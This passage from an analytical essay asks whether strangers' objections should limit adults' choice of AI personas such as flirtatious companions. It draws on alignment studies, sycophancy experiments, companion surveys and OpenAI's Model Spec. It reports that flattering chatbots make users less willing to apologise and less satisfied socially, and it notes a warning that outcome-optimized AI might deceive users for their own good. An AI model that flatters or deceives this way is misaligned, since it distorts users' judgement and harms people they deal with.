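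For its published comparison, OpenAI used participants' rankings of the replies by their own preference. It had a reasoning model rank the same four replies according to its Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the Spec is open to interpretation, and that the reasoning model had earlier learned from human preference data, which may have pushed its rankings towards the participants'.

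OpenAI's report doesn't mention the ranking by what is best for the world. It says the study aimed to reveal individual preferences and didn't necessarily bring in broader social factors, such as large-scale political persuasion, and that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. The world ranking would have been the obvious place to look for such concerns. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the data, concentrates on the criteria instead of the rankings. The published accounts therefore don't establish how far people's two rankings differ, though anyone could work it out from the dataset.

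Rankings for the beef question give a small indication of what such an analysis might find. Of the 14 people who judged it, eight gave the same ranking for themselves and for the world, and four others only added or removed a tie. One person ranked a reply defending beef as part of many cultures' heritage first for themselves but last for the world, where they preferred a reply that took no side. One prompt can't show much, and even if the two rankings usually match, that could mean that people already think of others when they say what they prefer, or that they didn't want to do the same task twice.

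Neither of OpenAI's rankings measures objections to a persona that someone else has chosen. Participants compared replies to prompts from a hypothetical user who had not set up a persona. They didn't say whether a reply they disliked should be available to an adult who wanted it. A study of that question could ask everyone to rate the same flirtatious reply but vary the explanation for it. In one version the participant has asked for it, in another a stranger has set up the companion, and in a third the model talks like this to everybody. The difference in ratings between the first two versions would measure disapproval of other people's choices much better than either ranking does.

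The criteria come closer to showing what people want from other people's AI. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of the four criteria the researchers kept for this prompt is that the model should affirm same-sex relationships as morally and socially legitimate. A parent with traditional beliefs has not asked for that and may not want it. Someone could still support the criterion for the sake of the child, a third party with a good deal at stake.

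Hitzig and colleagues combine the criteria in two ways. The full version weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 10. A new criterion that a participant writes and rates 10 has the same weight, because nobody else sees or rates it, so one person with a strong view can count as much as 16 people with moderate ones. The core version keeps only about four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt and, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views among participants.

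In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The higher-scoring reply matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. The criteria describe the group better than its individual members, which is a reason for caution in using them to decide what a particular user should get.

### Showing, following or matching disagreement

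Pluralistic alignment aims to represent or serve people's differing views rather than averaging them. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three forms of the approach, and an objector fares differently under each.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people hold. Asked whether a city should have more car-free streets, it would cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. This suits objectors who want their views heard. If someone asks whether AI romance is degrading, the answer should include the opinion of the man in another city who thinks it is. But the method fits answers to questions better than it fits personas. A companion that interrupted the conversation every few minutes to mention that some people find it degrading would represent his view faithfully, but its user would soon delete it.

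Steerable pluralism requires the model to follow a stated perspective. A man who disapproves of flirtatious AI companions can have an assistant that shares his view, while a woman who wants such a companion can have one. The test for steerability does not count his wishes about her conversations. Steering by group is riskier, because an app could class her as a member of a religious community and let most members' opinion of flirting determine how her companion behaves. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model which responds to a demographic label may be relying on stereotypes.

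Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If 30 per cent of a country thought that chatbots should flirt on request, a companion chatbot would agree to about 30 per cent of such requests. This makes little sense for a companion, though it may be sensible for a model that simulates opinion polls.

A model can also match users' preferences overall while giving individuals the worst possible result. Suppose 80 per cent of one group want flirtation, and 20 per cent of another group of the same size do. A model that flirts with 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second flirts with half of all users, which is the share who want it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with these proportions.

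Developers must decide what to ask people about, as well as whose preferences to match. The same people may give very different answers to "Would you want your chatbot to flirt?" and "Should chatbots flirt with adults who ask?" Only the second question covers other people's chatbots, so the choice of question settles whether objectors count, even if the model matches the answers perfectly.

### Personalised training and the fixed floor

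A more radical proposal is to train on each user's own preferences. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of raters like direct replies and 40 per cent like careful caveats, the model becomes direct with everyone. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and length gets a model that doesn't suit them in any of the three respects.

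Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such differences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 frequent users and compared each ranking with the one for all users. The average correlation was 0.43 under one standard method and 0.04 under another, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

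Unlike OpenAI's participants, these people judged answers to their own questions, so their votes barely involved strangers' choices. The low correlations probably exaggerate how much people differ. Some users cast as few as 25 votes, while 20 models can form 190 pairs. A ranking from so few votes is very noisy, and noise alone pushes the correlation towards zero. Two methods applied to the same votes also gave very different figures, which suggests the same problem. It would help to know how well a ranking from half of a user's votes predicts the other half.

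Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with unusual tastes and makes nobody worse off. That is true only if we exclude external preferences. If the disapproval of the man in another city counts, he is worse off when the woman's companion learns to flirt the way she likes. The case for personalised training therefore assumes that objections like his don't count, although Gârbacea doesn't argue for this in those terms.

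The assumption is clearer in the limits Gârbacea proposes. Style and tone mainly affect the user, so a model may adapt them freely. It must treat facts, safety and content that harms other people the same way for everyone. Sensitive subjects, vulnerable users and emotionally charged situations fall in between, and personalisation there needs safeguards. The Cynical style clearly belongs in the first group. A flirtatious companion is partly a matter of tone but also emotionally charged, so the sister's worry would justify some protection for the user. The stranger's disgust would not justify any limit unless we counted it as an external effect, a term Gârbacea explains only by examples.

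Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distrust preferences more deeply. They propose a floor of minimum requirements, under which a model pursues competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. A model that reflected local opinion there might leave same-sex couples out of its answers. Their evidence concerns large populations, but the same reasoning applies to personas. If the majority in such a country decided which personas were allowed, a man there would not be able to have an AI boyfriend.

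But the floor wouldn't necessarily protect his companion. It rules out a persona that lies about medicine or helps with bribery, whoever wants it. It doesn't give users the right to choose a persona that other people dislike. Kazeev and Phan would treat many disputes about values as legitimate trade-offs in which a model should adapt to the people it serves, who could be the user or the surrounding majority. To protect the user, the floor would need an extra rule giving priority to the person having the conversation.

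The floor could also be a problem for companions for a reason unrelated to objectors. Kazeev and Phan say that a model shouldn't assert what it represents as false, even if the user likes hearing it. The woman's companion tells her it missed her. The floor forbids this if it is an assertion, even though nobody is deceived, but it is probably fine if both sides understand it as a line in a story. They would allow a model to draft a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial, which doesn't quite settle the companion's case.

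The two proposals also treat the sister's objection differently. Gârbacea starts from the user's preferences and adds safeguards. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by whether its results serve the user's own goal, not by whether the user enjoyed it. If the user wants to be less lonely and the companion makes her lonelier, it is failing her, and the sister's objection would be useful evidence of that even if the user gave every conversation five stars. Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system optimized only for results might learn to deceive people for their own good, so they treat honesty as a limit that a better outcome cannot override.

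### Who sets the bounds

Both proposals need someone to decide what users may and may not change. Kirk and colleagues propose tiers for law, companies and users, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one. Companies may base their limits on ethics and community norms, but also on strategy or profit. Kirk and colleagues think a racist or extremist model risks serious harm to other people, whereas a merely rebellious one may be acceptable.

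The framework proposed by Kirk and colleagues has no tier for people who object to someone else's AI. They can lobby for a law or complain to the company, and a complaint may succeed because it is right or because it is bad for business. Kirk and colleagues recognise that setting the bounds of personalisation means weighing individual autonomy against the stability of society, and that philosophers would do this differently. On their reading, Mill would allow any personalisation that harms nobody else, while Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might ask whether it serves the common good. The common-good test would give objectors more grounds to object.

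Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Under either procedure, an objector could argue against a persona without getting a vote on each user's choice. This is close to counting the reasons behind an objection, and it gives the public a better way to take part than anonymous ratings do. It would work less well for people who struggle to explain their reasons or don't know about the consultation.

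### Limiting how much anyone can lose

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose still adding up everyone's preferences, but with a floor on each person's welfare. The developer chooses the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep everyone at or above the floor. The researchers measure welfare against a baseline model that picks between two possible replies at random.

In symbols, let *Uₙ* be person *n*'s welfare under the model, *wₙ* the weight that person gets and *bₙ* their floor. The developer maximises

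w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the answer is the same as for an ordinary weighted sum in which extra weight goes only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

Suppose 100 users who each gain 5 units from a companion and 10,000 objectors who each lose 0.1 all share one model, which flirts on request with probability *p*. Relative to a baseline where a coin toss decides whether it flirts, each user's welfare is 5(*p* − ½) and each objector's is −0.1(*p* − ½). The objectors' total loss from flirting is larger than the users' total gain, so maximising the plain sum means the model never flirts, which leaves each user 2.5 units below the baseline. A rule that nobody may fall more than 0.5 units below the baseline would require the model to flirt at least 40 per cent of the time. The rule never restricts flirting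 for the objectors' sake, because none of them can fall more than 0.05 units below the baseline.

This directly addresses the worry that many faint objections can outweigh a few people's serious loss. It doesn't require anyone to test for external preferences or examine the objectors' motives. It would also protect the husband if his loss were large enough.

The result also depends heavily on how the developer sets the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention the option of limiting each person's loss to a fraction of the most that person could gain. If the fraction is a fifth, an objector, who can gain at most 0.05 units, may lose only 0.01, so the model may flirt at most 60 per cent of the time. A single objector would impose this limit on all 100 users. Unlike a floor set in units, which protects people with a lot at stake, a floor set as a fraction protects everyone's opinion equally, however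 little they care.

The researchers also describe a limit that works in the opposite direction, reducing the weight of people whose preferences would burden everyone else too much. This doesn't reliably prevent meddling, because the calculation ignores whose conversation is at issue. If a woman wants her AI companion to flirt with her and 10,000 people object, the calculation treats her preference as a burden on everyone else.

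Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floor on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI replies. They measured each person's welfare by how well the model's replies fit that person's choices. Without the floor, some people did worse than under the random baseline, whether the developer maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or drew a person at random to decide. The floor removed the largest losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that drop. A reply that fails a user and a reply that offends an onlooker would both count as harm, so a developer who thinks only the first is harm would have to separate them before using the method.

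## Whether persona choices affect others, and what objections rest on

Much of the argument so far depends on facts that researchers can check. If a persona makes its user harder to live with, a developer has to count that harm to others even after excluding everybody's disapproval. If it doesn't, the remaining objections are worries about the user and plain dislike of what she is doing, and it matters how common each is.

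### Flattery and quarrels

The best evidence about effects on other people concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot.

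People who got the flattering replies were less willing to make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent in the three experiments. The 10 per cent figure is from the real quarrels, where the difference was about half a point on the scale. Half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

The person who goes without the apology may never have used a chatbot, so this looks like a real effect on a third party. But Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, and left out a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap, perhaps most of it, could come from criticism making people more contrite. The comparison is still useful to a developer whose users choose between flatterers and blunt critics, but it can't show whether a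 flatterer leaves a user's friends worse off than no chatbot would. The experiments also measured participants' intentions rather than their later actions, and some participants with real quarrels may have had nothing to apologise for.

One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, which were either warm and human-like or plain and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to participants' willingness to make amends. A user who switches from ChatGPT's Efficient style to its Friendly one therefore probably does not harm her friends, as long as the advice stays the same.

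The persona may not stay the same, though, and people can end up with a flatterer they didn't choose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic. In the paper's tests of 14 models, when a profile of an invented user came before that user's question, the models agreed about 7 percentage points more often in cases where they should have corrected or questioned the user. A friend with a good objection to flattering personas therefore has a similar objection to features that give a model information about the user.

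*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no AI. Each of the 1,500 participants made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give to another person or put into a common fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to flatter more, or no chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it (a standard deviation is a unit based on how much people's answers vary). Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Of 249 researchers who gave forecasts, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot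 to push people further apart. The more flattering version had no detectable effect in either direction compared with no chatbot.

These results make it less likely that flattering AI generally makes people more selfish. But moving participants away from their first leaning didn't necessarily make them kinder, since some who had meant to give generously may have given less. Dividing money also doesn't hurt people's pride the way admitting fault to a friend does. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people make up less readily after talking to a flatterer than to a critic. It is still unclear whether they also make up less readily than if they had talked to nobody.

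Warning users that a chatbot is a flatterer may not reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used the same flattering chatbot to discuss a real quarrel. Some saw no warning, while others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first identified the chatbot as an AI, the second added that it might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third also included that such agreement had been shown to damage relationships. The two stronger banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot. None of the banners measurably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, though the estimates do not rule out a small benefit.

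This weakens the case for one of the milder remedies, moving a flattering persona to a labelled setting. The label would tell users what they were getting, but it might do little for the people they quarrel with. However, the participants hadn't chosen the flattering persona, and someone who picks one as a joke may take it less seriously.

### What three weeks of flattery did

A single conversation about a quarrel is a poor model of talking to an AI companion most evenings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial, randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about matters such as whether to end a friendship.

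At the end of the study, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. When they wanted advice, they also came closer than the neutral group to treating the chatbot as the equal of friends and family. But compared with the neutral group, they did not cut back on time with other people or feel less understood by them. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effect on users' emotional well-being.

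The drop in satisfaction gives some support to the sister's fear that the companion will leave the user lonelier. But the drop was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. They also chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should do the most damage. However, the chatbot kept no memory of past conversations, so a companion that remembers its user for two years could have a larger effect.

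The husband complains that he gets fewer evenings with his wife. The trial found no such loss on average, but this is only weak evidence against him, because the researchers fixed the number of conversations, while his wife decides how long to talk. He might still be affected in a subtler way. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, people felt they had already talked their problem through, and expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand it would take more effort. These effects were weaker when the other person was a romantic partner.

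The same researchers also tested whether flattery turns users against the people they are discussing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This is consistent with the suspicion that the critical chatbot caused part of the gap in the quarrel experiments. The result isn't conclusive, because someone can see a friend's side and still not apologise.

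People liked being flattered about their personal lives. When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people want sympathy when they have a personal problem and information when they have money to allocate. Or ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as most people like.

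Trials of emotional use more generally have had mixed results. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a several-week randomised trial in which some users got relief or company, while heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to become more reliant and lonelier. It is hard to tell whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more, because people decide how heavily to use them.

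The evidence on romantic companions is even thinner. Another review, *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, notes that research on them relies on observation rather than randomised trials. The sister could be right about her sister's companion, but she can't cite an experiment on anything quite like it.

### Partners of companion users

The largest survey of couples comes from two American institutes that promote marriage and family life. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 dating, engaged and married adults aged 18 to 30 about AI companions (the sample size comes from KSL's news report, *Secret soulmates?*). Fifteen per cent regularly talked to a chatbot that simulates a committed romantic partner. Willoughby and colleagues also cite a Gallup survey in which 10 per cent of people aged 18 to 28, with or without a partner, did something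 similar at least monthly.

Thirty per cent of these users said their partner knew nothing about the AI companion, and another 25 per cent said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware. Half said they wished their partner would behave more like the AI. Companion users also reported less stable relationships and worse communication with their partners.

A heading in the summary says that the companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but the text below it acknowledges that the survey can't show this. Everyone answered only once, so it may be that people in unhappy relationships are more likely to seek out a companion. The institutes also start from a strong view, calling companions "counterfeit" and saying that exchanges with them can never be genuinely relational. None of this makes the figures wrong, but 15 per cent of 2,431 is only about 365 people, and those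 people were estimating what their partners knew.

In public posts, by contrast, writers are more often open with their partners about AI companions than secretive. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) classifies 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In 4.1 per cent (about 60 posts), the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI, and in 0.7 per cent (about 10), the writer was keeping it secret from a partner. People who hide a companion from a partner are presumably also less likely to post about it. Most writers were single or mentioned no partner, which suggests that many users have no partner who could object.

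We rarely hear from the partners themselves. For Futurism's *Poison Tongue*, journalists interviewed more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key part in the end of their marriage or long relationship. Some described receiving page after page of psychological jargon that their spouse had generated with ChatGPT. Their losses are real and their own, so they would count even under Dworkin's filter. But nearly all were in the middle of a divorce, and we can't tell from so few people, all sought out by journalists, how often this happens or whether the marriages would have survived without the chatbot. Their complaint also has little to do with romance, because the AI advised the spouse in the quarrel, much like the flattering chatbots in the experiments.

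The teacher's fear about society as a whole is the least studied of all. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals could add up across hundreds of millions of users. This is reasonable, but their trial measured only people who talked to the chatbots. To test the teacher's claim, researchers would have to find out whether people who don't use companions have a harder time in places where many others use them.

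### What people say they want from AI

We can't tell from surveys of companion use who would forbid it. Someone who has never wanted an AI girlfriend may be content for others to have one, and some users may think companions should be illegal.

Open-ended answers come a little closer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI how to behave and to describe in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do. A researcher read every answer and recorded which values it mentioned and whether the writer was for or against them.

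Human-like behaviour divided people more than almost anything else that they mentioned often.

| What the AI should do | People who mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave like a human | 229 | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Seek a relationship with the user | 60 | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Keep to safety limits on content | 162 | 106 | 18 | 38 |

Human-like behaviour was mentioned by 229 people, 15 per cent of the sample. Of those, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent rejected it. Many of those in favour only wanted a friendly tone or fewer robotic phrases, not necessarily a companion. Only 15 people, 1 per cent of the sample, rejected an AI that seeks a relationship. The 96 per cent who didn't mention the subject may not mind, or may just have been thinking about something else.

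A few people gave reasons for rejecting a human-like AI. Some worried that it might "replace human relationships", which is close to the teacher's objection. One called it "very creepy", which sounds more like the objection from the man in another city. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people gave each kind of reason.

Some respondents distinguished a default from a boundary without being asked to. One wanted the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language unless the user expressly requested it. These people reject a persona as a default but accept it as a user's choice, so a developer who recorded them as opponents of human-like AI would misread them. Others wanted absolute limits, such as never recommending anything illegal. There is no count of either group, so the responses don't show that most people who dislike a persona would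 let others have it.

The survey's question also makes the answers hard to use here, because it asked for principles that an AI would "always try to follow". Some people probably thought this meant their own assistant, while others thought it meant everybody's. The rankings in OpenAI's collective alignment study have a similar weakness. Interpreting the answers also often required judgement. When a second researcher independently coded a tenth of the PRISM answers, the two researchers agreed only moderately.

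### Why people restrict other people's choices

Economists have studied the motive more directly, though with money rather than chatbots. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, B. Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels let some participants decide which payments others could choose from. The payments came at different dates, so an impatient person could take less money sooner. The participants who set the options often removed the impatient ones, even though they could have given advice instead. They believed that removing them was good for the people choosing.

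Participants removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future. A common justification for such rules, that cash available today tempts people into choices they regret, doesn't apply in that case. They acted as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own ideals, and didn't seem to be protecting others from temptations that participants themselves struggled with. Those who intervened were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

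If the same is true of AI companions, many people who object for the user's sake are sincere, and a developer shouldn't treat their concern as a cover for disapproval. But their idea of what is good for the user may come largely from how they would like to live themselves. The sister may believe the companion is bad for the user partly because she would be ashamed to have one herself. Her concern would then be less distinct from the stranger's disapproval than it looks, and evidence that the user is happy might not satisfy her. The experiment can't show how common this is for personas. Talking to a companion is also a much more intimate choice than taking money early, and people may be more reluctant to interfere with it, or much more eager to.

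### A trial and a survey that would help

To test whether AI companions affect people other than their users, researchers could pay a random half of existing users to stop for a month. They could then ask the partners and friends of both groups how things had been, without telling them who had stopped. Assigning romantic chatbots to married volunteers instead would be hard to justify. If the effect on partners were half the 0.20 standard deviations that Ibrahim and colleagues found for users' social satisfaction, the trial would need about 1,570 couples in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Users who keep their companions secret from their partners would also be unlikely to enrol those partners.

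Researchers could use a survey to find out what people's objections rest on. They could describe an adult with a flirtatious AI companion, ask whether the developer should withdraw the companion, and vary the facts of the case between respondents. The figures below are invented to show how the answers would be interpreted.

| Facts in the description | Want it withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Her husband sees less of her, she is getting lonelier, and such habits are spreading | 60% |
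| The same, but her husband loses nothing | 54% |
| The same as the first, but she is doing well | 42% |
| The same as the first, but the habits aren't spreading | 52% |
| Nobody is any worse off | 18% |

Suppose people object whenever at least one of their reasons applies. Then 6 per cent object only for the husband's sake, because they stop objecting when his loss is removed. Another 18 per cent object only for the user's sake and 8 per cent only for society's. These three groups account for 32 points of the 42-point fall from 60 to 18 per cent. The other 10 per cent have more than one of these reasons and would stop objecting only if all of them were removed. The last 18 per cent object although nobody is worse off, as the man in another city does.

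That last figure, 18 per cent, is probably too high, because some people won't believe that nobody is worse off. The survey should ask respondents afterwards how likely they think the companion is to do some harm. If a third of the 18 per cent still expect harm, only 12 per cent clearly object out of disapproval alone. Each person should also see just one version, because someone who called for a ban in the first case may do so again in the last simply to seem consistent.

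A stranger who objects for the husband's sake isn't in the husband's position, so the survey would also need a sample of real partners. *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, a study of attitudes to sex robots and platonic love robots, includes statements that could be adapted for them. One is "I would like my partner to get rid of this robot." Another is that the respondent alone should take care of such needs for their partner. A husband who agrees with the second statement might still object after getting all his evenings back. His objection would then rest on a claim to be the only one his wife flirts with, and a developer might well weigh that differently from a loss of time.

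The answers would be more useful to a developer if researchers also asked whether people want the companion removed from the listed options or made impossible to get at all, and measured how much they care. To measure this, researchers could give each participant a small bonus and let them spend part of it on having their view sent to the company, though some people may keep the whole bonus only because they doubt that the company would listen.

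## What developers and lawmakers do with such objections

Companies and legislatures have had to decide without a survey like that. OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow, so anyone can check how it treats people outside the conversation. American states have passed a series of laws on companion chatbots, mostly to protect children.

### Who can give the model instructions

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank second, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on its models, and then the user's own instructions. Guidelines rank lowest, and users can override them without mentioning them. For example, avoiding swear words is a guideline, so someone who asks for a realistic pirate gets one who swears.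 OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this level, including those on tone and style, to avoid being paternalistic.

Other people have no place in this ranking. Suppose the woman with the flirtatious companion pastes in a message from her sister telling it to stop. The model shouldn't obey the message, because quoted text has no authority unless the woman tells the model to do what her sister asks. This is close to Cederborg's second condition, under which a preference about someone counts if that person approves of counting it. OpenAI presumably had a different purpose, such as stopping malicious text on a website from taking control of the model.

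OpenAI also doesn't want the model to decide for itself whether a request is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the post's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify selling tobacco. Tobacco does far more damage than flirting with software, so a model that followed this example could hardly refuse to flirt just because strangers find it degrading, unless the company wrote a rule against it.

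OpenAI does write rules to protect other people when it expects serious harm. One root rule forbids content that demeans people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or similar characteristics, so no user can have a persona that is a racist caricature, even if many people would enjoy it. Other insults mostly fall under a weaker rule against abuse, a default that an explicit instruction can override. If a user complains that a colleague types slowly, the model shouldn't start mocking the colleague, but the user could probably get a few jokes about the typing by asking for them.

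Another commitment might help the husband somewhat. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to optimise replies for revenue, or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. This rules out designing a companion to keep his wife talking longer than she wants, though OpenAI still judges whether the time she spends benefits her.

Disapproval alone can still have an indirect effect, because one of the three goals behind the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". Suppose the man in another city posts a flirtatious transcript and a million people share it in disgust. The ranking of instructions gives their disgust no weight, but OpenAI might still change a rule to protect its reputation. It would then be weighing objections by how much publicity they attracted, which none of the philosophers discussed earlier would defend. OpenAI says that its goals aren't direct instructions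 to the model, though they should help settle ambiguous cases. Its legal and communications staff also help shape the rules.

### What OpenAI did with the public's proposals

OpenAI used survey participants' disagreements with its Model Spec to propose changes to the document. It separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the rules already intended, from changes of principle, and was less willing to change higher-level rules. Internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against the company's safety policy, its product plans and dangers not visible in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

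Two summaries of the outcome, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on three decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
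| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content because it could harm the people who receive the messages, who are outside the conversation. Many participants wanted such content, but the company decided that their wishes didn't outweigh the possible harm. This is much closer to weighing the reasons behind preferences than to counting how many people hold them.

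In both cases where OpenAI held back, participants wanted users to have more freedom than the company would give them. The survey therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the public asked it to take a persona away from other people. It might look for a harm, as it did when participants wanted tailored political content. Or it might readily agree, since refusing a feature is usually less risky for a company than providing one.

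### Sexual content for adults

The dispute over erotica predates Altman's October 2025 announcement. After OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". The company said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while keeping "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Those two exceptions protect identifiable people, like the colleague whose likeness a user might borrow for a companion, but they don't address objections to erotica in general.

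The October announcement drew much criticism. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman defiantly defended the decision. In a post that Futurism quotes, he added that the reaction had surprised him and that he had meant erotica as just one example of giving adults more freedom. Taken literally, this means that other people's moral disapproval shouldn't decide what adults can have.

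The Model Spec of October 27 still barred erotica. Under this rule, a user who asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train should get a story full of tension but nothing explicit. The model can be more explicit where the context justifies it, such as in scientific or artistic work. OpenAI placed the rule at the system level, which exists partly so that the company can vary rules by users' age. It could therefore lift the ban for verified adults while keeping it for everyone else. But in September 2026, A Crítica reported that people who asked ChatGPT for erotic content still ran into the old restrictions.

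Before the announcement, the stated reason for waiting was unfinished work on safeguards. By the time the company shelved the plan in March 2026, advisers and investors had also objected. Investors who fear for a company's reputation usually expect other people to disapprove, so disapproval may have influenced the decision through them, though the record doesn't show that it was the deciding factor. Altman made his remarks five months before the reversal, so they don't rule out that influence.

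When Altman made his announcement, rivals including Elon Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit companions (Fortune, 2025). In Harsanyi's terms, OpenAI has refused to provide this kind of persona itself, but it hasn't stopped adults from getting one elsewhere.

### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers have different developmental needs. In August 2026 the company launched a version of ChatGPT for this age group. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes its tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. This version also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

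Parents can block access to the chatbot at certain hours, and those with linked accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. The alerts contain limited information, and parents can't read the conversations. This is a fairly careful compromise, since a parent's concern counts even without the child's approval, but the child keeps some privacy.

Elgan argues that the teen version amounts to an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features but chooses to leave them on for adults because they make money. Like the sister's objection, his is made for the sake of adult users. It would be strong if ChatGPT told every adult that it had feelings for them, because most of them would never have asked for that. It is weaker when an adult has set up a romantic companion on purpose. A feature can also be dangerous for a 14-year-old and harmless for a 40-year-old, so offering two versions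 doesn't prove that the adult one is harmful.

### New York's twelve features

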